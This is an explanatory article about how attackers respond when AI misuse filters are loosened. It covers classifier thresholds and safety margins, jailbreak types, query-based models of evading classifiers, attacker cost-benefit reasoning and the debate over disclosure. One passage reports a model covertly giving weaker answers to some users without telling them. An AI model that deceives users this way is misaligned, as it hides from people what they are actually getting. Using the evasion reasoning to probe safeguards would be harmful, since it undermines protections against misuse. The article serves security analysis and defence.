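# How attackers respond when an AI misuse filter is publicly loosened

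## What misuse filters do and what it means to loosen one

A misuse filter, also called a safeguard classifier, automatically screens requests to an AI model, or the model's answers, and blocks those it classes as harmful. AI companies use these filters mainly in fields where a capable model could help someone do great damage, above all cyberattacks and biological weapons. The filters also block a good deal of harmless work, so companies revise them. A loosening is any change that makes a filter allow requests it used to block. Companies sometimes announce a loosening publicly, as the US company Anthropic did in August 2026 for biology questions put to its model Claude Fable 5. Legitimate users welcome these announcements, but people who want to misuse the model can also read them.

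### How a filter works

Developers train their main AI model to decline dangerous requests and also run a filter beside it. The filter is a separate system, usually a smaller AI model. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes how the company builds its own. Staff write rules in ordinary language about what to allow and forbid, generate artificial examples from the rules, and train the filter on those examples. Under these rules, Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making Schedule 1 chemicals, the most tightly controlled class under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

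The trained filter gives higher scores to exchanges that look more harmful, and engineers choose a threshold above which the system blocks an exchange. The scores and the threshold together determine the boundary between what the filter allows and what it blocks. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set their thresholds according to the refusal rate they were willing to accept, which in most of their tests was 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot exchanges.

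Their final system works in two stages. A probe, which is a calculation on the main model's internal activity that takes very little compute, scores every exchange while the model is still writing. About 5.5% of traffic scores high enough to go on to a larger classifier. The system then bases its verdict on a weighted combination of the two scores (0.55 for the probe, 0.45 for the classifier). The researchers ran it for a month on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, recording its verdicts without acting on them, and it flagged 0.05% of queries.

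A block can lead to a plain refusal or to a fallback, in which a less capable model answers instead. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the checks cover everything the model takes in, including files and search results, so a document can trigger a block that the user's own words would not. In Anthropic's apps, an Opus model then answers, with a notice that the model has switched. Programmers who use Fable 5 through its API get a refusal unless they have set up the fallback themselves. That is probably why *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026), which tested the model through the API, recorded 1,945 refusals and no fallbacks. On one of its benchmarks, 266 of 305 refusals were empty and the other 39 contained substantial clinical reasoning that the filter had cut off, so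 blocks evidently occur both before an answer begins and partway through it.

A visible block lets honest users see why the answer got worse, but it also gives feedback to anyone probing the filter, that is, sending trial requests to learn where the boundary lies. Anthropic acknowledged this in a June 2026 statement: "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust." The software developer Simon Willison posted the statement after the company gave up a filter that had been invisible to users (Willison, 2026).

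### False positives, misses and the safety margin

A false positive is a harmless request that the filter blocks. In July 2026, Okonkwo and colleagues found many false positives in Fable 5, which refused 17.4% of the questions in MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions, and 99.4% of the cases in RareBench, which asks for the diagnosis of rare diseases. Two older Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5 refused almost nothing in either set. Fable 5 was also inconsistent, answering two of the three Marfan syndrome cases in one part of RareBench and refusing the third.

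A miss, or false negative, is a harmful request that the filter lets through. The same filter can produce both misses and false positives. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) tested 16 combinations of model and surrounding software and found that refusals depended more on a request's wording than on the underlying biology. As a result, alarming keywords could block a legitimate task, while a request that concealed a hazard could get through.

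Filtering misuse is difficult largely because of dual use, meaning that the same knowledge serves legitimate and harmful ends. Anthropic's page on Fable 5's cybersecurity filter sorts requests into four groups. Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, help attackers far more than defenders. High-risk dual use includes developing exploits, which professional security testers do every day. Low-risk dual use leans towards defence, and benign use covers work like debugging. In the high-risk group, a licensed tester can be distinguished from an intruder only by context, and little of that is available to a filter.

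Anthropic builds a safety margin into its filter, deliberately blocking some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. The diagrams in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) arrange requests from benign through ambiguous to harmful and place the filter's boundary well inside the benign range. The boundary for Fable 5 is further into that range than the one for earlier models, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through.

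The margin also protects against some jailbreaks, which are ways of wording or arranging requests to get past a model's safeguards. Anthropic distinguishes minor jailbreaks, which reach only into the margin or a little beyond, from narrow ones that unlock a specific harmful behaviour and universal ones that unlock a whole class. If this is right, a thinner margin creates a risk that will not be visible in ordinary traffic. A trick that used to get an attacker some harmless but blocked material may now get dual-use material from beyond the boundary.

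### Three ways to loosen a filter

The simplest way to loosen a filter is to make it less sensitive by raising its threshold. The filter gives each request x a score s(x) and blocks x whenever s(x) ≥ t, where t is the threshold. If engineers raise the threshold to t′ and leave the scores alone, the filter blocks a subset of what it blocked before. Harmful requests that got through before still get through, and any with t ≤ s(x) < t′ now get through too. On the same traffic, the number of misses stays the same if no harmful requests score in that range and rises otherwise. A company that trims a safety margin this way is assuming that there are none.

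Retraining the filter to draw a finer boundary changes the scores themselves. The new filter can allow harmless requests that the old one blocked and catch harmful ones that it missed, so false positives can fall without an increase in misses. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for this purpose. It sorts biological content into three risk sets so that developers can block the tiny fraction that might enable a catastrophe and allow the rest.

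Some evidence suggests that the gain is real. Refusals on live traffic fell from 0.073% under Anthropic's previous filter system to 0.050% under the final one that Cunningham and colleagues describe. Hired attackers also found serious vulnerabilities at a lower rate, down from 13 in 695,000 attempts to 1 in 198,000. The second comparison is weak evidence, because the old rate would have produced only three or four in 198,000 attempts, and the two systems guarded different models. Still, nothing in it suggests that reducing refusals led to more missed attacks.

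*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) found the same independence in the opposite direction, with refusals of harmless requests rising without a measured gain in detection. It gave 19 models protein-design tasks in matched sets of three. The task was the same within each set, but the target was a harmless human protein, a protein from a dangerous pathogen, or a toxin or similarly controlled agent. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.3% of the harmless versions, and its successor, Opus 4.7, refused 76.6%. Both refused all of the most dangerous versions, so reversing the added strictness would not have lowered detection as measured by this test. But because both models scored 100%, the test can't show whether the stricter one catches more disguised requests, which a wide margin is meant to stop. It also measured the model and filter together rather than separately.

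A retrained filter that misses fewer harmful items overall may still let through some that the old one caught. Engineers call these errors negative flips.

The remaining kind of loosening changes the rule about what is forbidden. *BioSecBench-Refusal* puts the acceptable level of dual-use risk on "a sliding scale set by human values and governance norms", and a company may decide to accept more of it. Error counts from before and after the change are then hard to compare. If a company stops forbidding a topic, answers on that topic no longer count as misses, so it records fewer misses even though the model gives out more information. A fair comparison scores both versions of the filter against the same rule, preferably once with the old rule and once with the new one. Real updates often mix the kinds of loosening. For the August 2026 biology update, Anthropic both rewrote the rules and retrained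 the filter.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a model receives 1,000,000 biology requests, of which 100 are harmful. All the figures in the table are invented.

| | Old filter | New filter |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests blocked (of 999,900) | 199,980 (20%) | 29,997 (3%) |
| Harmful requests blocked (of 100) | 99 | 97 |
| Total blocks | 200,079 | 30,094 |
| Misses | 1 | 3 |

Blocks fall by about 85%, and misses triple. The company could truthfully publish the first figure, but readers could not work out the second from it. If the new filter had caught all 100 harmful requests, blocks would have fallen by 84.96%, and if it had caught none, by 85.01%. The difference is small because harmful requests are so rare in this traffic. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that fallbacks fell by about 85% but gives no miss rate.

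Retraining made the new filter in the example better at separating harmful requests from harmless ones. Suppose that the scores of harmless and harmful requests follow two bell curves of equal width. Raising the old filter's threshold until it blocked only 3% of harmless requests would then have let about 10 of the 100 harmful ones through, whereas the new filter lets through 3. The company used most of this improvement to reduce false positives, but it could have used more of it to reduce misses. A more accurate filter is therefore not necessarily safer.

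The company also cannot easily count misses after release. The new filter allows 969,906 requests, 3 of them harmful. A reviewer who read 10,000 of these at random would have about a 3% chance of finding any of the harmful ones. The company therefore has to estimate the miss rate using test sets of known harmful requests and hired attackers. Both kinds of estimate become outdated as the requests a filter receives change over time, which is called drift.

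### Telling the effects of a loosening apart

The example so far assumes that attackers behave as they did before the filter was loosened. The extra harm let through under that assumption is the change effect, which here is 2 requests. Now suppose that the company announces the change, and that the next 1,000,000 requests include 150 harmful ones instead of 100, some of them aimed at what the filter now allows. The filter misses 6% of the 150, or 9, which is 8 more than before it was loosened. The change effect accounts for 2 of those 8, and the other 6 come from what attackers did differently. If they did it because they heard the news, those 6 are an announcement effect.

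Some of the 50 additional requests may reflect displacement, meaning that attackers moved from another provider, model or method instead of starting afresh. If 40 of the 50 came from people who had been using a rival's model, the company's logs would show a 50% rise in attempts, but the worldwide total would have risen by only 10. Criminologists call displacement "malign" when it makes matters worse, as the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing explains in its guidance for police, and a move from a weak model to a much stronger one would fit the term.

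Each effect needs its own measurement. To measure the change effect, the company can run the old and new filters on the same requests, collected before anyone outside knew of the update and labeled without using either filter. To measure the announcement effect, the company could loosen the filter quietly, announce the change some weeks later, and compare the number and kind of harmful attempts in the two periods, counting both those the filter caught and those it missed. Attackers may discover the unannounced change by probing, so the quiet period shows what they learn without an announcement. Displacement shows up only in data from elsewhere, either in other providers' logs or in accounts and methods that investigators can follow from one service to another. Evaluators cannot check everywhere, and the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing advises them to start where there is a specific reason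 to expect a shift.

Crime research shows that dates matter because crime can fall before a prevention measure starts. *Anticipatory Benefits in Crime Prevention*, by Smith, Clarke and Pease, collected reports on prevention projects at 211 sites. Only 52 were detailed enough to show when an effect began, and in 22 of those, crime fell before the measure started. Publicity was one of ten possible explanations. Others included seasonal swings, measures that had quietly begun early, and the tendency of an unusually bad spell to end by itself. Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *The role of publicity in crime prevention*, examined 42 English burglary schemes, found a significant drop just before the work began, and attributed it mainly to local publicity. They recommended excluding the last quarter before the start from the baseline, since offenders have already begun to react by then. The same precaution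 applies to a filter whose loosening is leaked or announced in advance. However, these schemes all advertised more protection. A burglar who hears of a patrol can respond just by staying away, but an attacker who hears of a loosened filter still has to find a use for it.

### Who attacks, and what they can spend

Attackers differ most in what they can spend, whether that is time, money, skill or patience.

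Curious testers want to see whether they can beat the filter. They have spare time, cheap accounts and techniques already in circulation, and many publish what they find, so others can use it for free. Anthropic charges for some requests that its filters block before the model produces any output, including those the biology filter blocks. The policy is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, and it makes running thousands of trials expensive for these testers.

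Criminals have money and expect a return on it, so they will compare the price of getting past one filter with the price of the next best tool. In June 2026, Anthropic reviewed a reported bypass of Fable 5's cybersecurity filter and found that several less capable models could identify the same software vulnerabilities. A criminal who wanted only those vulnerabilities had no reason to pay for the bypass. Displacement should be most common among criminals because they have alternatives and little attachment to any one tool.

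State groups can pay for staff, automated tools and months of work. The red-teaming results of Cunningham and colleagues give an idea of what attackers can achieve with such resources. Hired attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one serious vulnerability, which took 30 hours to discover. Participants in a bounty programme found no universal jailbreak for an earlier two-stage version, but expert testers outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. A filter that stops attackers with few resources may therefore fail against those with more. If a group can work out for itself what a filter blocks, an announcement that the filter has been loosened saves it some trial and error but perhaps does little else to help.

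Experts with a cover story rely on their knowledge. Anthropic warns that sophisticated actors make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research, and a trained biologist can do that in a few well-informed requests, too few to draw attention. How much such a person gains from a loosened filter depends on what it newly allows. Trained biologists gain almost nothing from explanations of lab results or textbook biology, but they gain a great deal if the filter allows requests that resemble professional research, because their questions may be word for word the same as a legitimate scientist's.

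## Theory: what an attacker learns from an announcement

An announcement matters to attackers only if it changes a decision, such as whether to try, what to ask for, or how much effort to put into disguising the request. Researchers have modelled such decisions mathematically since at least 2004, first for spam filters and later for the rules that banks and universities use to choose applicants. The models differ mainly in how much the attacker knows at the start, so comparing them can help estimate how much an announcement helps an attacker.

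### A game between filter and attacker

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) describes a game between a filter designer and an attacker. The attacker has malicious items, such as spam messages, and may alter them before the filter scores them. Every alteration makes the item less valuable to the attacker, since a spam message that no longer mentions the product sells less of it. The attacker gains a fixed amount, ΔU, for each item that would have been blocked but gets through because it was disguised.

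In this game, each feature of a message, such as the presence of a word, adds to or subtracts from the message's score s(x), and the filter blocks the message if the score exceeds a threshold t. The difference s(x) − t is the gap that a disguise has to close. For each blocked item, the attacker looks for the set of alterations that closes the gap with the least loss of utility, and uses it only if that loss is smaller than ΔU. Finding this set exactly is NP-hard, which means that no known fast method always works, but Dalvi and colleagues give a quick approximation.

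Suppose, in their model, that closing one unit of gap costs the attacker 4 and success is worth 20, so items with a gap below 5 are worth disguising. The company then raises the threshold by 2, and the attacker knows it. Items with an old gap of up to 2 now get through unaltered, which is the change effect. The gap also shrinks by 2 for every other blocked item, so items with an old gap between 5 and 7 become worth disguising. A loosening can therefore let through some harmful items from well outside the band that the company meant to open. Retraining is less predictable, because it changes the weight of each feature and may widen the gap for some items while narrowing it for others.

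Dalvi and colleagues assume that the attacker and the filter's designer know everything, including each other's costs and the filter's exact weights. They also assume that the attacker expects the designer not to have planned for disguised messages. In one collection of 481 spam messages, 94 got past the filter undisguised, and all 481 got past it when an attacker under these assumptions could disguise them only by adding words. Because this attacker already knows everything, an announcement would teach them nothing. The model therefore covers how attackers respond to a loosened filter, but not how they respond to news of the change.

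### How many trial requests an evasion takes

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, drop the assumption that the attacker knows the filter. Their attacker starts with one blocked item and one allowed item, and can send the filter any other item to see whether it is blocked. The attacker also has an ideal item, such as the most persuasive version of a sales message, and wants to find an allowed item that is almost as close to it as the filter permits. Lowd and Meek ask whether the number of queries needed grows moderately (polynomially) with the number of features or much faster.

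For linear filters, which add up weighted features as in the previous game, the growth is moderate. If the features are continuous quantities, the attacker can get as close as they like to the smallest alteration that evades the filter. If the features are yes-or-no properties and every alteration counts equally, the attacker can find an evasion that needs at most twice the minimum number of alterations. This holds even though determining whether a given feature affects the verdict can be NP-complete, so an attacker can evade a filter without understanding it. Some other filters are much harder to evade. For example, if a filter allows only two items and the attacker knows one of them, the attacker can find the other only by luck or exhaustive search.

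Lowd and Meek also simulated the attack on two spam filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. The median number of queries ranged from about 9,000 to 261,000, depending on the filter and on the list of words the attacker could use. More than half of the disguises were within 17% of the minimum number of changes needed. In 16% of runs against one filter and 28% against the other, the search failed at the start because the attacker could find no single change that altered a verdict.

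Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010), in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, extend the result to filters with curved boundaries, provided that either the blocked items or the allowed items form a convex set. (In a convex set, the straight line between any two members stays inside the set.) If the blocked set is convex and the cost of a disguise is the sum of its separate alterations, their basic method needs at most 2 × D × L queries. D is the number of features, and L is

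log₂( log₂ G / log₂(1 + ε) ), rounded up.

G is the lowest cost that the attacker knows will work divided by the highest cost that they know will fail. ε is how far above the minimum cost they are willing to go. With 1,000 features, G = 1,000 and ε = 10%, L is 7 and the search takes at most 14,000 queries. If costs instead combine like straight-line distance, as the square root of a sum of squares, Nelson and colleagues prove that any method needs more than 10³⁷⁹ queries in the worst case with the same numbers. The difficulty of evasion thus depends on the attacker's costs as well as on the filter.

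Nelson and colleagues did not study announcements, but their formula gives a rough idea of how many queries different kinds of news would save an attacker. In their model, it is far more useful to know where the boundary moved than how far. Suppose an announcement helps the attacker judge how far away the boundary is, cutting G from 1,000 to 10. L then falls from 7 to 5, and the search from 14,000 queries to 10,000. If the announcement instead reveals which one of the 1,000 features to alter, and in which direction, the search takes about 7 queries.

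Attackers may also have knowledge from before the update. Lowd and Meek left open whether such knowledge lasts, asking, "Will the knowledge to defeat a classifier today be of any use tomorrow?" It will if a company only raises the threshold, because everything that got through before still does. If the company retrains the filter, old evasions may stop working, and an attacker who reads only that the filter now blocks less could easily overlook this.

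### Public rules and hidden rules

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) studies ordinary applicants rather than criminals. One player, Jury, publishes a rule for accepting people, and the other, Contestant, reads it and may alter an application in response. In the paper's example, a school favours children from homes with many books, so parents fill the attic with unread ones. Contestant gets 1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection, minus an amount that depends on the alteration, so altering is worthwhile only if that amount is less than 2. Jury wants the verdict to match the applicant's true quality before any alteration.

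If the cost of an alteration depends only on separate values for the starting point and the end point, Jury can efficiently compute a rule whose accuracy under gaming is close to the best possible. For general costs, finding even a near-optimal rule is NP-hard. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) adds that Jury cannot efficiently find even a local optimum, a rule that no small change would improve, unless the complexity classes P and PLS are equal, which is widely believed to be false.

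In the simplest case, each applicant has a position on a line, those above 0 are qualified, and everyone can move up by at most b. Jury should set the pass mark at b, so that all the qualified applicants, and only they, can reach it. A safety margin can work the same way if it is as wide as the distance attackers can move by disguising their requests. Trimming a wider margin down to that width does no harm, but trimming it further lets attackers in. Honest users inside the margin, like the qualified applicants between 0 and b, have to make an effort to pass, for example by rewording a request.

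Hardt and colleagues designed their rules to work in public because, as they put it, "Secrecy is not a robust solution to the problem". Rules can leak, and outsiders can learn them from decisions. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, examine what happens if Jury designs a rule f to withstand gaming but then hides it. Applicants study a sample of past decisions, form an estimate f̂ of the rule, and alter their applications to suit the estimate. The "price of opacity" is

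err(f, f̂) − err(f, f),

which is Jury's error rate when applicants respond to their estimate minus its error rate when they respond to the real rule. If the price is positive, Jury would have done better to publish.

Let E be the applicants whose verdict depends on whether they know the rule. Ghalme and colleagues prove that secrecy increases Jury's error whenever E's share of the population is more than twice Jury's error rate under openness. Even a good estimate of the rule can produce a large E, because people who alter their applications end up close to the boundary, where a small mistake in the estimate can change the verdict. In a simulation based on 20,222 loan requests from the lending site Prosper, secrecy added about 9 percentage points of error when applicants had seen few decisions, and still added about 4 when each had seen 4,096.

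They also prove that everyone in E passes under a public rule and fails under a hidden one. The price of opacity counts each of these failures equally, whether the hidden rule wrongly rejects a qualified borrower or correctly stops an attacker. That is reasonable for many loans but not for a filter against biological weapons. Suppose secrecy makes a filter wrongly block 4% of all requests and correctly block another 0.01% that come from attackers. The price of opacity is then 3.99 points, which favours openness. But if one miss does more damage than 400 false positives, secrecy is the better choice. So the result does not settle whether a misuse filter's rule should be public, but it does identify the honest users whom secrecy harms. In the loan data, these were disproportionately people with few contacts to learn from.

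Hiding an update can also leave people acting on old information. In *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, Shao, Xie and Yang (2025) model people who cannot see the current rule and so respond to a weighted average of past ones. They find that withholding the current rule can make the decision-maker's results worse. After a silent loosening, honest users might keep avoiding topics that the filter now allows. A decision-maker can also release only part of a rule, which *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) finds can improve accuracy even though it makes gaming easier.

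*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020) measures the "cost of transparency", which is the performance of the best secret rule, assuming that secrecy prevents gaming, minus the performance of the best public rule once people have gamed it. Since people also game secret rules to some extent, the figure is an upper bound on the performance lost by making the rule public. A company could in principle estimate it before publishing anything, if it knew how difficult evasion is for different attackers.

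### Which assumptions hold for a language-model filter

Attackers do not know the exact scores of a commercial misuse filter, so they lack the complete knowledge that Dalvi and colleagues and Hardt and colleagues assume. The query models fit better, because a refusal or a fallback notice reveals the filter's verdict. But those models assume that the filter stays fixed and always gives the same verdict on the same item. A company can retrain its filter during an attacker's search. The main model also words its answers differently each time, so a filter that checks those answers may block a request once and allow it on the next attempt. Attackers then have to repeat their queries, which slows the search but does not prevent it.

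Anthropic charges for some blocked requests, and a company can also close accounts that send too many. If the company closed each account after 100 suspicious queries, the 14,000-query search above would use up 140 accounts. Needing that many accounts would deter a curious tester but probably not a state group.

The assumptions about the shape of the problem look weakest. Nelson and colleagues let their attacker query any combination of features, but acknowledge that a real attacker must send a real object, such as an email, and would generally struggle to construct one with the desired features. The features in a modern filter come from a neural network that processes the text, and there is no particular reason to expect the filter's blocked or allowed requests to form a convex set. The guarantee of a short search and the enormous lower bound both depend on convexity, so neither carries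 over, and the mathematics does not show that these filters are safe. Hired attackers in Anthropic's test found one serious vulnerability in 30 hours without such a guarantee.

Spammers succeed as soon as their message arrives, whereas someone misusing an AI model needs a correct and usable answer. Disguising a request may change the answer, and the main model may refuse a request that the filter lets through. Novices may also be unable to tell whether the answer is right. Evasion is therefore less valuable to novices than to experts. But a harmful project may require several answers. If it requires three, and loosening the filter triples the chance of getting each one, the chance of getting all three rises 27-fold, assuming the chances are independent. A test that measures the filter's misses one request at a time would understate that change.

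### When the news changes an attacker's decision

Suppose that a successful attack is worth 1,000 to an attacker and that each attempt costs 20. An attempt has a 1% chance of success under the old filter and a 3% chance under the new one. The attacker does not know which filter is running, but thinks that the company has loosened it with probability q. The expected gain from an attempt is

1,000 × (0.01 + 0.02q) − 20 = 20q − 10.

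An attacker who puts the chance of a loosening at 10% expects to lose 8 and stays away. If an announcement raises that estimate to 80%, the attacker expects to gain 6 and attempts an attack. The decision changes when the estimate, q, is 50%.

Attackers with other costs may not react at all:

| Cost of an attempt | Expected gain at q = 10% | Expected gain at q = 80% | Response to the news |
|---|---|---|---|
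| 5 | 7 | 21 | Tries either way |
| 20 | −8 | 6 | Starts trying |
| 40 | −28 | −14 | Stays away either way |

The announcement changes the decision to attack only for attackers whose attempts cost between 12 and 26. Those with lower costs were already attacking, though they may now attack more often, and attacking is still unprofitable for those with higher costs.

Attackers can also probe the filter themselves. Suppose a probe reliably shows whether the company has loosened it. An attacker who starts at q = 10% has a one-in-ten chance of discovering an opportunity worth 10 per attempt, so the probe is worth 1 for each attempt they plan to make. Someone planning one attempt would pay at most 1 for the probe, while a criminal group planning 1,000 attempts would pay up to 1,000. If the probe costs more than 1 but less than 1,000, the group can find out without an announcement, and an announcement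 only saves it the cost of probing. The same announcement gives the one-time attacker information they would not have paid for.

Occasional attackers also learn little from their own attempts. After ten failures, at a cost of 200, an attacker who initially estimated q at 10% should lower that estimate only to about 8%. Even one success in ten attempts should raise it only to about 22%, well short of 50%. The announcement should therefore mainly affect people who attack occasionally and watch their costs, and have much less effect on persistent groups that probe routinely.

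This reasoning assumes that the announcement is a surprise. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its head of product management, Dianne Na Penn, said the company was already working on improvements to the safeguards. Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher who had just joined Anthropic, called them "a little too trigger-happy for launch" and hoped for later tuning. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports both remarks, which gave anyone who read them reason to expect a loosening. If attackers already put the chance at 40%, an announcement that raises it to 80% changes the decision only for those whose attempts cost between 18 and 26. Part of the effect would have come before the announcement, so the timing of any measurement matters.

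Attackers may also wrongly conclude from an announcement that the filter is weaker. If the company has retrained the filter so well that each attempt still has a 1% chance of success, the newcomers lose 10 per attempt on average. But about one in a hundred of their attempts still succeeds, so an announcement can increase harm even when the update has not weakened the filter.

A company can offset the attraction with penalties. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, add audits to the applicant model and find that audits deter cheating exactly when the chance of detection times the loss from being caught is at least the gain from cheating. In their example, faking an asset report costs 0.2, qualifying honestly costs 0.6, and being caught costs another 2. With a 5% chance of detection, the expected cost of faking is 0.3, so the applicant fakes.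 With a 40% chance, it rises to 1.0, so the applicant qualifies honestly.

In the filter example, an attacker who is sure of the loosening gains 10 per attempt. A 2% chance of losing an account worth 500 would cancel that gain. But Ebrahimi and Franceschetti assume that people know the audit policy in advance. A penalty attackers have never heard of will not deter them, which is a reason to publicise account bans together with a loosening. Because audits also produce false accusations, welfare is highest when enforcement is just strong enough to deter.

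### The argument over disclosure

Swire's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004) begins with the computer-security slogan that there is no security through obscurity. Swire's mailing-list post about the article, *New paper on Security and Obscurity* (2004), contrasts this with the military saying that loose lips sink ships. Which one applies depends partly on how much an attacker learns from each attack. *Swire on Disclosure* (2004), on the Shostack + Friends Blog, explains that secrecy helps a defender most when attackers learn little. If a filter announces every block, attackers learn something each time, so by this measure keeping its rules secret should help less.

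Anthropic briefly tried to reduce that feedback. On June 9, 2026, it released Fable 5 with a 319-page system card, a document that describes a model's safety testing and safeguards. According to Goldman, one paragraph disclosed that the model would deliberately give weaker answers to requests for help with cutting-edge AI development, without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Users did see a notice when the biology or cybersecurity filter triggered a fallback.

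The company's reasoning, in the statement that Willison posted, resembles the query models. The company said that safeguards that "can be probed" take time to make robust, whereas hidden ones can be targeted more narrowly, which let it release the model quickly with very few false positives. In Lowd and Meek's terms, hiding the verdict keeps the attacker from getting a clear result from each query. A determined attacker could still compare the quality of the model's answers, but that is slower and less certain.

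Critics objected mainly to the deception. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to a leading model in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that "secret sabotage" strengthened the suspicion that AI companies use safety to justify monopolies. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI opposed the restriction itself, whether or not users were told about it. By the next day Anthropic had apologised and promised to make the safeguard visible. Users would now be told when a flagged request fell back to Claude Opus 4.8, and programmers would receive a reason for each refusal. A spokesperson warned that users might see more false positives while the company refined its filters. If Anthropic's reasoning is right, some of these would result from making the safeguard visible, because a filter that attackers can probe has to block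 more borderline requests.

Anthropic had always been open about having this safeguard, but it hid when the safeguard acted. The dispute was therefore about feedback on individual requests, which is a separate issue from whether to announce changes. A company can announce a loosening and still reveal little each time it blocks a request. Even without an announcement, each refusal can help attackers find the new boundary.

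The usual case for announcing is that attackers will find out anyway, as Hardt and colleagues argue. The payoff example supports this for large groups but not for people who make only a few attempts, who may be far more numerous. Defenders of disclosure can reply that the change would not stay secret for long, because thousands of honest users will notice that their requests have stopped failing and some will post about it. But scattered user reports would probably reach and convince fewer attackers than a statement from the company.

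Announcements also help honest users, since researchers who have given up on a model will not return to it unless someone tells them about the change. A company could instead write privately to the customers its filter had blocked most often. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* warns that a rule revealed to a few people can leak to everyone, but a partial leak would spread the news more slowly than a public announcement, and the private message could leave out details.

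Security researchers have long argued from experience that responsible disclosure of software flaws is a net benefit, because published reports help the people who repair software more than the people who attack it. Anthropic endorses this view in its July 2026 page on cybersecurity safeguards. The argument is weaker for a misuse filter, because a hospital that reads about a weakness in an AI company's filter cannot repair it the way a company can patch a flaw in its own web server. Outside researchers can still report what they find, and Anthropic has opened a reporting programme for them. This is a stronger reason to give testers detailed information, perhaps in confidence, than to tell the public.

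The case for disclosure is therefore stronger the more the information helps honest users and the less searching it saves attackers. Replying to Swire in *more on A Model for when Disclosure Helps Security*, Byrden (2004) noted that advocates of disclosure do not propose to reveal everything.

### How much to say

A company can announce a loosening at several levels of detail. The ratings in this table are judgements based on the models above, not measurements.

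| What the company reveals | Value to honest users | Value to attackers |
|---|---|---|
| That a change happened | Moderate: they know to try again | Low for those who probe, higher for occasional attackers |
| Its size | Moderate: they can judge whether returning is worthwhile | Low to moderate: it makes the change seem more promising |
| The topics | High: they can plan their work | High: the search becomes much narrower |
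| Examples near the boundary | High: they can see how to word a request | Very high: each example is a tested starting point |
| Thresholds | Almost none | Low if scores stay secret, very high if they leak |

Attackers can learn almost nothing about how many harmful requests a filter misses from a large fall in blocks, because the fall mostly reflects harmless requests, as the invented example in the first section showed. The announcement may still attract attackers who mistake the size of the fall for a measure of their own chances. Topics are the hardest level to decide on because they are valuable to both sides. The query model probably overstates their value to attackers, who usually know what they want to ask about and do not have to search every topic. News that a topic had been loosened would help them most if they could pass off a harmful request as part of that topic.

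An attacker who learns that a filter blocks everything scoring above 0.8 still can't tell whether it will block a particular request unless they can also find out how the filter scores that request. Cunningham and colleagues published the weights their system uses to combine its two scores, but outsiders can do little with these because they see neither score. If the filter itself leaked, an attacker could test any number of requests in private and use the threshold to tell which would succeed.

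Anthropic's July 2026 list of cybersecurity uses is an example of a highly detailed announcement. It sorts about 35 kinds of activity into the four categories described earlier, from prohibited to benign, and adds a group of topics that the cybersecurity filter does not cover, such as fraud and cheating in games. This detail helps honest users. An analyst who takes malware apart to study it can see that the company means to allow the work, and that a block is probably a mistake. A penetration tester, who breaks into systems with the owner's permission, can see that Anthropic expects to block such work until it has better ways to restrict access to people it trusts. Attackers can also learn from this that the filter may later be loosened, though only for approved users.

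The list is of limited value to attackers because it states the rule that Anthropic wants its filter to follow, not exactly what the trained filter blocks. Anthropic says that the filter still blocks a large fraction of the low-risk category and that some benign requests will fail too, and it warns that the filter may change. In the model of Hardt and colleagues, Contestant knows both the true standard and the published rule, but readers of the list know only something like the standard. They would still have to probe the filter to find where it departs from that standard.

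The same page proposes a scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks. One of its four criteria is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A technique that is already public gets the highest score on this criterion, while one that takes months of specialist work to find, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, gets zero. Publishing examples near the boundary could shorten that work, so by Anthropic's criterion it could make a jailbreak more severe even if the filter stayed the same.

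## Experiments: attackers and filters that adapt to each other

The models above describe how an attacker ought to respond to a filter. Experiments can measure how much an attacker gains from seeing the filter's verdicts, and how quickly a filter recovers when attacks change. In most of these experiments the attacker is a computer program, which limits what they can show about how attackers respond to an announcement that a filter has been loosened.

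### What feedback was worth to spammers

Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), compared two kinds of simulated spammers, those who could test messages against a filter and those who had to guess. Both padded their spam with words typical of legitimate email. As in *Adversarial Learning*, the researchers used two filters trained on Hotmail messages. The naive Bayes filter learned a weight for each word separately, while the maximum entropy filter fitted all the weights together. The table shows how many words the spammers had to add to get half of the blocked spam through.

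| Feedback | Naive Bayes: words (queries) | Maximum entropy: words (queries) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| Shorter search | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Longer search | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

The longer search cut the padding by 74% for one filter and 94% for the other. The shorter search achieved most of that reduction against the maximum entropy filter. The table also overstates how well spammers did when they had to guess, because it uses the best of four word lists for each filter. A spammer without feedback could not have known which list to use, and the list that worked best against naive Bayes was the worst against maximum entropy, where it took 735 words.

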